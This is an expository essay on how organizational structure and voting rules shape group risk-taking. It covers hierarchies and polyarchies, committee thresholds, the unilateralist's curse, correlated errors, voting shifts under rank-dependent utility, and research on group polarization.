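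Combining the two structures can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose two pairs of reviewers consider each project. Both members of a pair must agree, and either pair can approve the project. With the same reviewers as before, this accepts 74% of good projects and 7.8% of bad ones, which beats a single reviewer on both counts. *Human Fallibility* shows that enough layers of this kind would eliminate errors, and that only the cost of the reviewers prevents it.

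### Choosing how many approvals to require

A committee can also set its threshold somewhere between one approval and unanimity. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the best threshold in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*.

Suppose a committee has five members like the reviewers above. An approval is 3.5 times as likely for a good project as for a bad one (0.7/0.2), and a rejection is 0.375 times as likely (0.3/0.8). Three approvals and two rejections are therefore about 6 times as likely for a good project as for a bad one (3.5³ × 0.375²), and two approvals and three rejections are about 0.65 times as likely.

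The committee should accept a project if this ratio is greater than (1 − α)x₂/(αx₁), which compares the stakes in bad projects with the stakes in good ones. If good and bad projects are equally common and a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, the threshold is 1, so the committee should require three approvals out of five. It should require four if a bad project loses ten times as much as a good one gains, and two if it loses half as much. The committee is risk neutral in each case because it maximizes expected profit, but an observer who saw only the four-vote requirement might think it risk averse.

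Majority rule is best when a member is as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and the threshold is 1. A larger committee should require more approvals, but the number should grow more slowly than the committee. If the two errors are equally likely, the number of required approvals should rise by about one for every two extra members.

Reviews also cost money. Every member of a committee reviews every project, but a hierarchy can stop at the first rejection and a polyarchy at the first approval. If three reviewers each approve 40% of projects, a hierarchy needs an average of 1.56 reviews per project, a polyarchy 1.96 and a committee 3. Hierarchies and polyarchies therefore have an advantage over committees when reviews are expensive, although reviewing a project one person at a time may cause delays.

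### Evidence from mutual funds

Researchers rarely have records of the projects that an organization turned down. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, avoided this problem by studying 609 mutual funds, whose holdings show both the shares they bought and those they passed over. The funds made 153,457 decisions to buy between late 2004 and early 2007. He used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to identify 324 funds with one manager, 233 whose managers decided together, which he treated as requiring unanimity, and 52 whose managers each picked shares independently.

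To measure errors, Csaszar compared each fund's purchases with 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from shares the fund might have bought. As the theory predicts, funds with independent managers missed fewer good shares than the unanimous funds and bought more bad ones. They also bought more shares overall, averaging 26 a quarter against 16. He estimated that missing fewer good shares would, on its own, raise an annual return of 10% to about 11.3%.

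These results support the theory only modestly. Fund structure alone explained about half a percent of the variation in missed opportunities, though share prices are so hard to predict that a large effect would have been surprising. Single managers made errors at rates between those of the two kinds of team, but the differences from unanimous teams were not statistically significant. Single managers also bought slightly fewer shares than unanimous teams, although the theory predicts they would buy more. And some funds gave each independent manager a set number of shares to pick, which would increase the total however strict the managers were.

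Approving more investments does not necessarily mean taking more risk. A fund that spreads the same money over 26 shares may be safer than one that spreads it over 16, for the same reason that a company running many unrelated projects can be safer than one running a single large project. *An Efficient Frontier in Organization Design* (Csaszar, 2013) uses the theory to study a different question, how structure affects the balance between exploring new possibilities and exploiting known ones.

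### The unilateralist's curse

People who can each act alone may form a polyarchy without belonging to any organization. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each must estimate whether the release would do more good than harm, and their estimates contain random errors. If each country acts whenever its estimate is favourable, the release happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is favourable.

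Suppose an act is harmful and each of five actors independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The probability that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one of them acts. With twenty actors, that chance rises to 88%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

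When any one actor can act alone, the highest estimate of the act's value decides, even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased towards action. Adding actors makes the average estimate more accurate but the highest one more exaggerated. When any one actor can block an act, the lowest estimate decides. Five actors who each independently misjudge a good proposal as harmful 10% of the time will block it 41% of the time. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution in this way, although vetoes often reflect national interests as well as honest mistakes.

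Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation reduce their willingness to act or block alone by enough to cancel the bias. These people could first share what they know, but they may not know who the others are, the information may itself be dangerous, and people who share everything can still disagree.

Actors who can't communicate can raise their own standards instead. Each should ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because only then does their own choice make a difference. In one example, the true values of possible acts and the errors in the actors' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Four actors do best if each acts only when their estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. This stricter standard cuts the chance that somebody acts from 50% to about 9% when the act's true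 value is −1, but only from nearly 100% to 94% when it is +1.

A group can also leave the decision to one member or to a vote. If the five actors let the tallest decide, the chance of the harmful act falls from 41% to 10%, since only one person's error counts. A majority vote cuts it to 0.9%. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

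It is not obvious who should get a vote. A vote among those able to act leaves out everyone else the act would affect. It also leaves out people who never developed the ability to act because they thought acting was a bad idea, which biases the vote towards acting.

### Whether conformity would help

The main objection to the principle is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), calls it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

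They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have made people too timid, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction. The draft adds that humanity may have been lucky. If the many decisions to pursue new knowledge amount to one large bet, their frequent success is weaker evidence than it looks.

The reply about timidity also gives a reason against removing the curse, since doing so could make things worse if those pressures persist. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that they do. It says that conformity, loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding anything better to do still hold people back, and that a general rule of deference would hold them back further. The essay grants that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for more caution, but holds that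 people there already understand the dangers and should argue from specific harms.

Several of its examples don't fit the model. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied people whose aims they rejected, whereas the curse concerns people who share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, may have prevented a disaster by refusing to pass it on. His case supports giving each person a veto, not letting each person act alone. All three are also famous because they turned out to be right. Thomas Austin was wrong when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

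Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such dangers. Many people can propose a drug, but it then needs several approvals in turn. If five researchers each have a 10% chance of wrongly putting forward a harmful drug, and three later reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing the harm, the drug gets through about 0.3% of the time.

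Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such safeguards exist. His examples are small risks of extreme harm, such as the escape of a modified flu virus, and areas with little regulation, as when companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. He also includes new technologies, such as future AI, that could spread before anyone regulates them. This seems the most useful way to apply the idea, because it is much easier to check whether anyone else would catch a mistake than whether history has had too much or too little unilateral action.

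### Caution without a taste for safety

None of these calculations uses anyone's attitude to risk. Everyone in the hierarchy that rejected half of all good projects could be risk-neutral, and so could all five actors who did harm 41% of the time.

One way to tell whether a body is risk-averse or just hard to persuade is to offer it proposals with the same expected payoff but different amounts of uncertainty. A risk-averse body will approve the more uncertain ones less often, while one that is just hard to persuade will treat them all alike, provided its members do.

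Csaszar and Eklund show how easily an observer could mistake the effect of a unanimity rule for a dislike of risk. In the example that produced the earlier certainty equivalents of −2.5 and 4.4, the two members' utilities for a sure payoff of x are 5 + x and −5 + 3x. A gain of 10 gives them utilities of 15 and 25, and a loss of 10 gives them −5 and −35. If both must approve, the organization's utility is close to the lowest of three numbers: each member's utility and the sum of the two. The sum matters because when both members are likely to say no, the chance that both say yes is smaller than each member's own chance of saying yes. The organization therefore values the gain at about 15 and the loss at about −40, so it appears averse to losses. If either member can approve, it values the gain at about 40 and the loss at about −5.

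If members' judgments contained no random error, an approval rule could never take the group outside the range of its members' attitudes to risk. Suppose three people would always pay up to $300, $380 and $450 for a gamble. The group will pay up to $300 under unanimity, $380 under majority rule, and $450 if any one member can buy on its behalf, and each of these limits is also some member's own. A group becomes more cautious than its most cautious member, or bolder than its boldest, only because random error leads different members to say yes on different occasions.

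The calculations also assume that members vote the same way under every rule. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke find that members vote differently depending on the rule, and that this difference works against the rule's effect on the count.

### When members make the same mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that members judge independently, but colleagues rarely do. Csaszar defends treating fund managers as equally skilled partly because they often have similar training, but similar training also makes people likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose that all the members share a single judgment half the time and judge independently the other half. The correlation between any two members' votes is then 0.5.

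| Group and rule | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members at 40%, all must approve | 6.4% | 23.2% | 40% |
| 3 members at 40%, any one can approve | 78.4% | 59.2% | 40% |
| 15 members at 60%, majority | 78.7% | 69.3% | 60% |
| 5 actors at 10%, any one can act | 41.0% | 25.5% | 10% |
| 5 actors at 10%, majority | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |

When members' errors are correlated, every group behaves more like a single member, so the approval rule matters less. Correlation weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it weakens majority voting as a remedy even more. A vote makes the harmful act about 48 times less likely when errors are independent, but only about five times less likely when their correlation is 0.5.

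Bostrom and colleagues accept that a vote reduces shared biases only if members' biases are at least partly independent. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Anything the guru favours will win a majority, but the vote adds little information to the guru's opinion.

Requiring a second approval helps less when reviewers tend to miss the same dangers. Suppose a company's safety reviewer passes 20% of dangerous projects, and the company begins requiring approval from a second reviewer with the same error rate. The share of dangerous projects that pass would fall to 4% if the two reviewers' judgments of those projects were independent, but only to 12% if they had a correlation of 0.5.

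## How being one vote among many changes the vote

The calculations for approval rules assumed that members vote the same way under every rule. A vote matters only when it is pivotal, so according to expected utility theory, members should vote as they would choose alone unless voting gives them new information.

Suppose a group is choosing between a risky option r and a safe option s. Eliaz and colleagues describe a member's situation with two probabilities: a is the chance that her vote is pivotal, and b is the chance that the group picks the safe option when it isn't. If she votes for the risky option, her expected utility is

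a U(r) + (1 − a)[b U(s) + (1 − b) U(r)].

If she votes for the safe option, the first term becomes a U(s) and the rest stays the same. The difference between the two votes is therefore a[U(r) − U(s)], which doesn't depend on b. A small chance of being pivotal makes this difference smaller but can't change its sign, so she should vote for the option she would choose alone, whatever she expects the others to do.

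Being in a group can change how a member should vote if other members know something that she doesn't. *Group-Shift and the Consensus Effect* (Dillenberger and Raymond, 2017) gives an example in which three people vote by majority between options p and q, which are equally likely to be right. The first person always votes for p. The second knows which option is right and votes for it, and the third doesn't know. The third person's vote decides the outcome only when the second votes for q, which happens only when q is right, so she should always vote for q. Eliaz and colleagues set such cases aside and ask whether being in a group can change a vote when everyone has the same information.

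### Sharing the blame

In *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1962) presented people with 12 everyday dilemmas, each with a safer option and a riskier, more rewarding one. Groups that talked until they agreed accepted more risk than their members had on average when deciding alone. They suggested an early explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a joint decision because they share the blame if it goes wrong.

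Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1963), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, tested the idea with real money. In sessions of three, 336 students chose how hard an exam question to attempt. A question that 10% of people had failed paid 17 cents for a correct answer, and one that 90% had failed paid $1.50. Every level had an expected payoff of about 15 cents, so a student who chose a harder question took more risk for the same expected gain. The students chose levels for five questions alone, then for five more under one of five conditions. The table shows how much harder the men's second set was than their first, measured by the percentage of people who had failed such questions.

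| How the men chose the second set | Whose answers determined their pay | Change in difficulty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Their own | +2.4 |
| Jointly | Their own | +5.6 |
| Alone | One member's, picked by chance | −1.6 |
| Jointly | One member's, picked by chance | +9.4 |
| Jointly | One member's, picked by the group | +12.5 |

The prospect of answering on behalf of the others made the men more cautious when they chose alone, but seemed to make them bolder when they chose jointly. Wallach and colleagues suggest that someone who fails a question the group chose can feel that the group shares the blame. The women's results were weaker, and only the last condition produced a clear shift towards risk.

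The experiment doesn't establish that shared blame caused the shift, because the men who chose jointly also discussed the choice, and discussion can change people's minds. A follow-up, *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences*, found that members' later private decisions also moved towards risk. It too attributes the shift to diffusion of responsibility, but people deciding privately seem to have nobody to share the blame with. Runyan, who ran a further test of the hypothesis, called the earlier evidence equivocal.

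Diffusion of responsibility also seems to predict only risky shifts. If sharing the blame makes failure less painful, people should support more risk in a group than they would accept alone. But studies by Frode Nordhøy in 1962 and James Stoner in 1968 found cautious shifts as well.

### A vote as a gamble

Eliaz and colleagues show that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes can shift in either direction. Their argument starts from the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of expected utility theory that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Allais asked people to make two choices:

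- 100 million francs for sure, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of 100 million francs, or a 10% chance of 500 million

Most people took the sure 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. The second choice is the same as the first, except that in both options an 89% chance of 100 million is replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. Under expected utility theory, this replacement lowers the expected utility of both options by the same amount, so it shouldn't affect which one a person prefers.

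Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed in the 1980s, can account for this pattern. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and uses a function f to turn their probabilities into weights. The weight on an outcome is

f(chance of that outcome or a worse one) − f(chance of a worse one).

If f(q) = q, the weights are ordinary probabilities and the theory reduces to expected utility. If f is strictly concave, so that it rises steeply at first and then flattens, bad outcomes get more weight than their probabilities. With f(q) = √q, for example, raising the chance of nothing from 0% to 1% raises its weight from 0 to √0.01, or 10%, while raising the chance from 89% to 90% adds only about half a percentage point. This is why the extra 1% can matter much more in Allais's first choice than in his second.

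Suppose a member with this weighting function is offered a gamble with an even chance of utility 0 or 1. She gives the bad outcome a weight of √0.5 = 0.707, which leaves 0.293 for the good one, so the gamble is worth 0.293 to her. If the safe option also has a utility of 0.293, she is indifferent between the two when she chooses alone.

Now suppose she has a 50% chance of being pivotal (a = 0.5) and the group will take the gamble if she isn't (b = 0). If she votes for the gamble, she is certain to get it, and it is worth 0.293. If she votes for the safe option, she has an even chance of ending up with either. That gives her a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 0.293 and a 25% chance of 1. The weights are 0.5, 0.366 and 0.134, so the mixture is worth

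0.366 × 0.293 + 0.134 × 1 = 0.241.

She therefore votes for the gamble. If the group will instead take the safe option when she isn't pivotal (b = 1), voting for safety guarantees her 0.293 and voting for the gamble gives her the mixture worth 0.241, so she votes for safety. Her tastes and information are the same in both cases, but she makes a risky shift in the first and a cautious shift in the second.

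In both cases, voting for the gamble raises her chance of the bad outcome by 25 percentage points. When b = 1, the chance rises from zero to 25%, which adds 0.5 to the outcome's weight. When b = 0, it rises from 25% to 50%, which adds only 0.207. As in Allais's choices, the same increase in risk gets more weight when she would otherwise be safe.

Eliaz and colleagues prove that this holds generally under rank-dependent utility. A person exhibits the Allais paradox, in the slightly broader form they define, if and only if her votes follow a threshold. For any risky option, safe option and chance of being pivotal, she prefers to vote for the risky option when b is below some value and for the safe one when b is above it. If she would be indifferent between the two options when choosing alone, the threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the example the threshold is about 0.82, so she votes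 for the gamble unless the group is more than 82% likely to choose safety without her.

### Defaults under unanimity

If a group needs unanimity to leave a default, the default stands whenever a member isn't pivotal, so b is 1 if the default is safe and 0 if it is risky. In this model, unanimity protects the default directly and also makes members less willing to vote for a change.

The effect also applies to people who are not exactly indifferent. Suppose the same member sits on a committee of three, where each of her two colleagues has a 71% chance of voting to leave the default. Both do so about half the time, so a is again 0.5. Alone, she would take the gamble if its chance of success were above 50%. On the committee, she votes for it only if that chance is above about 64% when the default is safe, or above about 34% when the default is risky. Between those two figures, she votes for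 whichever option is the default.

Eliaz and colleagues apply this to a finding from 1995 that 75% of American households held no stocks, even though stocks had paid much higher returns than safer assets. If a couple must agree before making a risky investment and otherwise leave the money in a savings account, each partner has a reason to vote for the savings account. The model therefore predicts that couples invest more cautiously than otherwise similar people who live alone. Eliaz and colleagues knew of no data that confirmed or contradicted this prediction.

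They also apply the model to groups with no formal default. Football players in a huddle in the final seconds of a close game may expect the team to choose a risky play, which makes b close to 0 and gives each player a reason to support one.

### Rival explanations

Dillenberger and Raymond argue that such shifts are part of a broader "consensus effect", which also applies when both options are risky. Someone who is indifferent between two options when choosing alone will strictly prefer to vote for whichever one the group is sufficiently likely to choose. The two prove that people behave this way if and only if they dislike randomizing between equally good options, as the member above does when she values the mixture at 0.241 and each option at 0.293. Rank-dependent utility with a strictly concave f implies this dislike, as do other theories. Outside rank-dependent utility, a person can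 exhibit either the Allais paradox or the consensus effect without the other.

The consensus effect can make a group refuse a gamble that every member would accept alone. Suppose everyone on a committee has the weighting function above and the gamble has a 60% chance of success. Deciding alone, each member would value the gamble at 0.368 and choose it over the safe option, valued at 0.293. But if members are almost certain that the others will vote for safety, voting for the gamble mainly adds a small chance of a bad outcome, which they overweight. They all vote for safety, as each expected. They could equally all vote for the gamble, which would leave everyone better off. With a 40% chance of success, the committee could instead accept a gamble that every member would refuse alone.

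Dillenberger and Raymond find that this problem gets worse as the number of voters grows. The result becomes almost certain, and everyone whose dislike of randomness can outweigh their preference votes the same way.

Betweenness is the principle that a random mixture of two options should never rank above the better one or below the worse one. Anyone who obeys it will vote as they would choose alone, so any shift that comes purely from risk preferences requires a violation. Laboratory subjects violate betweenness in both directions. In *Violations of Betweenness and Choice Shifts in Groups*, Blavatskyy and Feri assume, based on several experiments, that people like mixtures that are mostly safe and dislike mixtures that are mostly risky.

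With that assumption, a member who is very likely to be pivotal always makes a cautious shift. One who is unlikely to be pivotal makes a risky shift if she is nearly sure what the group will otherwise do, and a cautious shift if she isn't. So when overturning a safe default requires unanimity and a member has little chance of being pivotal, Blavatskyy and Feri predict that she will vote for the gamble, whereas Eliaz and colleagues predict that she will vote for safety. Both theories predict that couples will be cautious because each partner is likely to be pivotal, so data on household investments wouldn't show which theory is right.

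A simpler explanation is that people conform. They may take the majority's preference as a sign of which option is better, or they may care about what the others want or what the others think of them. Conformity doesn't depend on how people weigh probabilities, and it can change a choice even when that choice is certain to count. But it is hard to distinguish from the other explanations in ordinary groups, because the option most members prefer is usually also the one the group will choose if a given member isn't pivotal.

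### Testing defaults against conformity

Jagau and Offerman (2017), in *Defaults, Normative Anchors and The Occurrence of Risky and Cautious Shifts*, separated the two in a laboratory experiment with 280 subjects. The subjects chatted online in groups of five for three minutes before anyone had seen the gambles. Each subject then made six choices alone. Three were between a sure €7 and a 20% chance of €35, €40 or €45, and three were between a sure €8 and a 55%, 60% or 65% chance of €16.

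The subjects then faced the same options in one of five versions of a group decision. In three versions, their choice had a 40% chance of counting, and otherwise they received a default. This corresponds to a = 0.4, with b equal to 0 or 1. In four versions, subjects learned which option most of their group had chosen earlier. In two of these, one randomly selected member's choice applied to the whole group.

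The version with a default and no information about the majority was the most likely to support the model of Eliaz and colleagues. In that version, subjects switched towards the default in 26.6% of possible cases and away from it in 24.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Risky shifts were more common towards the default (25.8%) than away from it (18.0%), but cautious shifts were not (34.8% towards and 36.5% away). The frequent switching in both directions suggests that many subjects were close to indifferent and chose partly at random.

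Information about the majority had a much larger effect. When there was no default and subjects chose only for themselves, those in the minority switched 42% of the time and those in the majority 14%. When the choice could apply to the whole group, the figures were 53% and 15%, so people may conform partly out of concern for what the others want. When choices could apply to the group, minority members who had first chosen the gamble switched to safety 67% of the time, while those who had first chosen safety switched to the gamble 37% of the time. There were too few such cases to test whether the difference was real.

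When the default and the majority pointed in opposite directions, subjects switched towards the majority 35.7% of the time and towards the default 22.9% of the time. The default made almost no difference to people in the minority, but people in the majority switched 22.9% of the time when the default favoured switching and 15.9% when it did not. Jagau and Offerman conclude that the evidence clearly supports conformity and gives only limited support to the model of Eliaz and colleagues.

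This seems right for the gambles tested, but the experiment used only one chance of being pivotal. The model also assumes that people combine uncertainty about the vote with uncertainty about the gamble, and the subjects may not have thought about the default this way. Someone who thinks only about the case in which her choice counts will choose as she would alone, however she weighs probabilities. Members of real committees may well think like her, in which case the theory would do no better outside the laboratory.

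Jagau and Offerman also discuss an unpublished 2010 experiment by Gurdal and Miller, in which a group took the gamble unless every member voted for the safe option. Eliaz and colleagues' model predicts a risky shift here, but subjects became more cautious. Gurdal and Miller suggested that people follow a norm of caution in groups. Jagau and Offerman point out that a vote for the gamble was pivotal only if everyone else had voted for the safe option, so a member who cared about the others might not want to impose the gamble on them.

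If members know what the majority prefers and move towards it, conformity can't make the group refuse a gamble that every member would take alone, but it can if they misjudge one another's preferences. Jagau and Offerman told their subjects the majority's actual choice, but committee members often have to guess. Five people who each prefer the gamble might all vote for the safe option because each believes the other four want it.

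## How discussion moves groups towards extremes

Committee members who talk before they vote learn what the others want and why, and hearing the reasons can change what a person would choose alone. Early studies of this effect used hypothetical choices, and for several years they seemed to show that discussion makes groups take more risk.

### The risky shift

For a master's thesis at MIT, Stoner (1961) used a questionnaire of 12 dilemmas by the psychologists Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan. In one, Mr. A is an electrical engineer with a wife and child. His job offers lifetime security, a modest salary and a generous pension. A new company with an uncertain future offers him higher pay and perhaps a share of the ownership. The respondent ticks the lowest chance of the company succeeding at which Mr. A should take the new job. The choices are 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10, plus an option that he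 should not take it whatever the odds. A lower figure means accepting more risk.

People first answered alone, then discussed each dilemma in a group until they agreed. Stoner's groups accepted more risk than their members had accepted on average when alone. This was a surprise because most people believed that groups were more cautious than individuals (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016, *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*). The shifts were typically smaller than the gap between one printed answer and the next, but other researchers kept finding them.

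In their 1962 experiment with Daryl Bem, described earlier, Wallach and Kogan also asked members to answer privately again after the discussion. These private answers had moved as far towards risk as the groups' decisions, and the change was still there two to six weeks later. The discussion had therefore changed members' own views as well as the group's decision. People who answered twice without a discussion did not shift, which counts against a theory, mentioned by Zajonc et al., that people take more risk in a group simply because they are seeing the problem for the second time.

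A change in these answers need not mean a change in anyone's attitude to risk. Suppose a respondent gives the new job a utility of 1 if the company succeeds and 0 if it fails, and gives the old job a utility of 0.5. This person requires a 5 in 10 chance of success. Then someone points out that an engineer can easily find other work, which raises the utility of failure to 0.3. The respondent now requires a chance p such that

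p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5.

The solution is about 29%, so the respondent ticks 3 in 10. The questionnaire records this as a risky shift, although the respondent has changed only their view of how bad failure would be.

Belovicz and Finch (1971) objected in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon* that the evidence came almost entirely from this one questionnaire. Runyan found in *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds* that groups choosing a gamble for an outsider took about as much risk when the outsider was real as when he was hypothetical, which offers some reassurance. But groups took more risk when their decision was only advisory than when it was binding, and groups of friends took more than groups of strangers. Groups only give advice on the questionnaire's dilemmas, so their answers may overstate how much risk they would accept if they had to carry out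 the decision.

### From risk to extremity

On some dilemmas, discussion regularly made groups more cautious. In one, a father of two with no savings considers selling his life insurance to buy a speculative stock. Most people advise against it unless the odds are very good, and after talking they usually become more cautious still. Stoner reported in 1968 that discussion tended to move groups towards risk or caution depending on which one widely held values favoured in that dilemma.

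Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found in 1969 that discussion also strengthens opinions that have nothing to do with risk. French students who began with a favourable view of Charles de Gaulle and an unfavourable view of Americans held both views more strongly after discussing them, as Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) recount in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*. Moscovici and Zavalloni used the term group polarization for this effect, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Risky and cautious shifts are then two cases of it. According to Brauer and colleagues, more than 200 studies have found the effect in groups whose members all lean the same way.

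Polarization concerns the group's average, which can become more extreme even if no member does. Suppose four people rate a project from −3 (far too risky) to +3 (well worth the risk). Three give it +2 and one gives it −2, so the average is +1. If the dissenter adopts the majority's view, the average rises to +2, even though the highest rating is still +2. In *Group-Induced Extremization*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed a number of experiments and concluded that shifts occur mainly in groups like this one, which begin with a majority on one side and a minority on the other. They did not think this was the only cause.

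*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) provides better evidence that a group's decision can fall outside the range of its members' initial judgments. More than 3,000 jury-eligible people considered cases in which a company might have to pay punitive damages. Each wrote down an award, and then they deliberated in more than 500 mock juries. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' initial awards. In 27% of juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had chosen beforehand.

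The jurors also rated how severely the company deserved punishment. Deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as in the familiar pattern, but dollar awards tended to rise whichever way the jury leaned. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that people find arguments for a higher award more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. This could move a group in one direction whatever its members' initial leanings. A committee in which "think of what could go wrong" always sounds more responsible than "think of what we could gain" might become more cautious in the same way.

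Deliberation also made the dollar awards more erratic, whereas averaging the six jurors' separate awards would have cancelled out some of their individual whims. A company facing these juries would have had a harder time predicting what it would pay than if single jurors had set the award.

### Hearing new arguments

The explanation with the most experimental support is that people learn new arguments for the side they already favour. According to persuasive arguments theory, a person's view of a question depends on the arguments they have thought of. Suppose three people have each thought of two arguments for taking a risk and one against, so each leans mildly towards it. Their arguments in favour are all different, but they have all thought of the same objection. After they share their arguments, each knows of six for and one against, and leans strongly towards the risk.

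If the members had all thought of the same two arguments in favour, they would have learned nothing from the discussion and should not shift. If instead their objections differed, they would end up with two arguments for and three against, and might reverse their decision. The theory predicts polarization in like-minded groups partly because people are more likely to voice arguments that support their own leaning, so objections that only one member has thought of may never come up.

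To isolate the effect of arguments, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur exposed people to new ones without revealing where the other members stood. Brauer and colleagues cite these studies as support for the theory, along with Bishop and Myers's finding that the number of arguments and the side they favour predict the size of the shift well.

### Wanting to compare well

The main rival explanation is social comparison theory, which starts from the finding that most people think they are better than average at whatever their group values. Suppose three people admire boldness. Each would advise Mr. A to move if the new company had a 5 in 10 chance, and each assumes that most people would insist on 7 in 10. When they discover that all three said 5 in 10, they realize that none of them is bolder than average. To stand out again, each lowers the figure to 3 in 10. In a group that admires prudence,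 the same motive would push the figure up.

Once all three have dropped to 3, they are level again, so something has to stop them from continuing to 1. Brauer and colleagues quote the psychologist Roger Brown, who wrote that a virtuous person differs from the mean "in the right direction and to the right degree". "The right degree" allows for a limit but doesn't specify it.

In the experiments that isolate comparison, people see the others' positions but none of their arguments, the reverse of Burnstein and Vinokur's design. Brauer and colleagues report that seeing the average answer, or the spread of answers, is enough to produce polarization without any discussion. That is awkward for a theory based on arguments, although its defenders can reply that people who learn what others think will try to work out why and so come up with new arguments themselves.

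*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes a test for which the two theories make opposite predictions. Two experiments with 455 undergraduates used groups split about evenly between opposite sides of a question. If members want to stand out among those who agree with them, discussion should drive the two sides further apart. If they learn from arguments, discussion should bring the sides together, because each hears reasons it had not considered. The two sides moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

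The result favours the persuasive-arguments explanation, but that interpretation depends on whom members compare themselves with. Someone who wanted to look good to the whole group, and not only to their own side, might also move towards the middle.

*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. It is a reply to Sanders and Baron, who suggested in 1977 that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make shifting easier. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the evidence for both processes in 1986 and concluded that both occur, often together, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. His conclusion remains reasonable, since people shift when they hear arguments without learning others' positions and also when they learn those positions without hearing arguments.

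### Following the group's identity

A third theory, self-categorization, holds that members conform to their idea of a typical member, which they form by contrasting their own group with others. Members of a bank's lending committee, for example, might see themselves as more careful than the bank's traders. Their idea of a typical member would then be more cautious than the average member really is, and conforming to it would make the committee more cautious.

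Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson tested the identity theory in 1990 with choice dilemmas. They predicted that a group would move towards caution when it compared itself with riskier outsiders and towards risk when it compared itself with more cautious ones. A group in the middle would settle on its own average. Their subjects converged on a riskier position for dilemmas that favoured risk and a more cautious one for dilemmas that favoured caution, but the persuasive arguments and social comparison theories also predict this. Unlike those theories, the identity theory implies that one committee, with the same members and arguments, could shift either way depending on which rivals it compares itself with.

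### Talking oneself into it

People in a discussion also state their own views repeatedly, and Brauer and colleagues suspected that this alone might make the views more extreme. They put 140 students into 35 groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as legalizing marijuana. The students met in pairs for one minute at a time, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue. A fixed schedule kept the number of times a student spoke about an issue almost unrelated to the number of times they heard about it.

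Students' views became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. In a second experiment, Brauer and colleagues told members of some groups to use each other's arguments and members of other groups to avoid doing so. Repeated expression had more effect in the groups told to use them. When members seem to persuade each other, they may therefore partly be persuading themselves, with encouragement from the others.

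### What the standard theories miss

In *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017), people who had chosen to bet on the same team discussed how much to wager. Groups that backed the favourite raised their average wager after talking, but groups that backed the underdog did not. Neither persuasive arguments theory nor social comparison explains this difference. Persuasive arguments theory predicts a rise in both kinds of group, since members of either could give each other new reasons for their choice. Social comparison predicts that a norm in favour of risk would raise wagers whichever team a group had picked.

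*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) makes a related criticism, that both theories predict polarization whenever like-minded people discuss a matter of judgment, however their opinions are initially distributed. But that distribution seems to matter a great deal, as Lamm and colleagues' review suggests.

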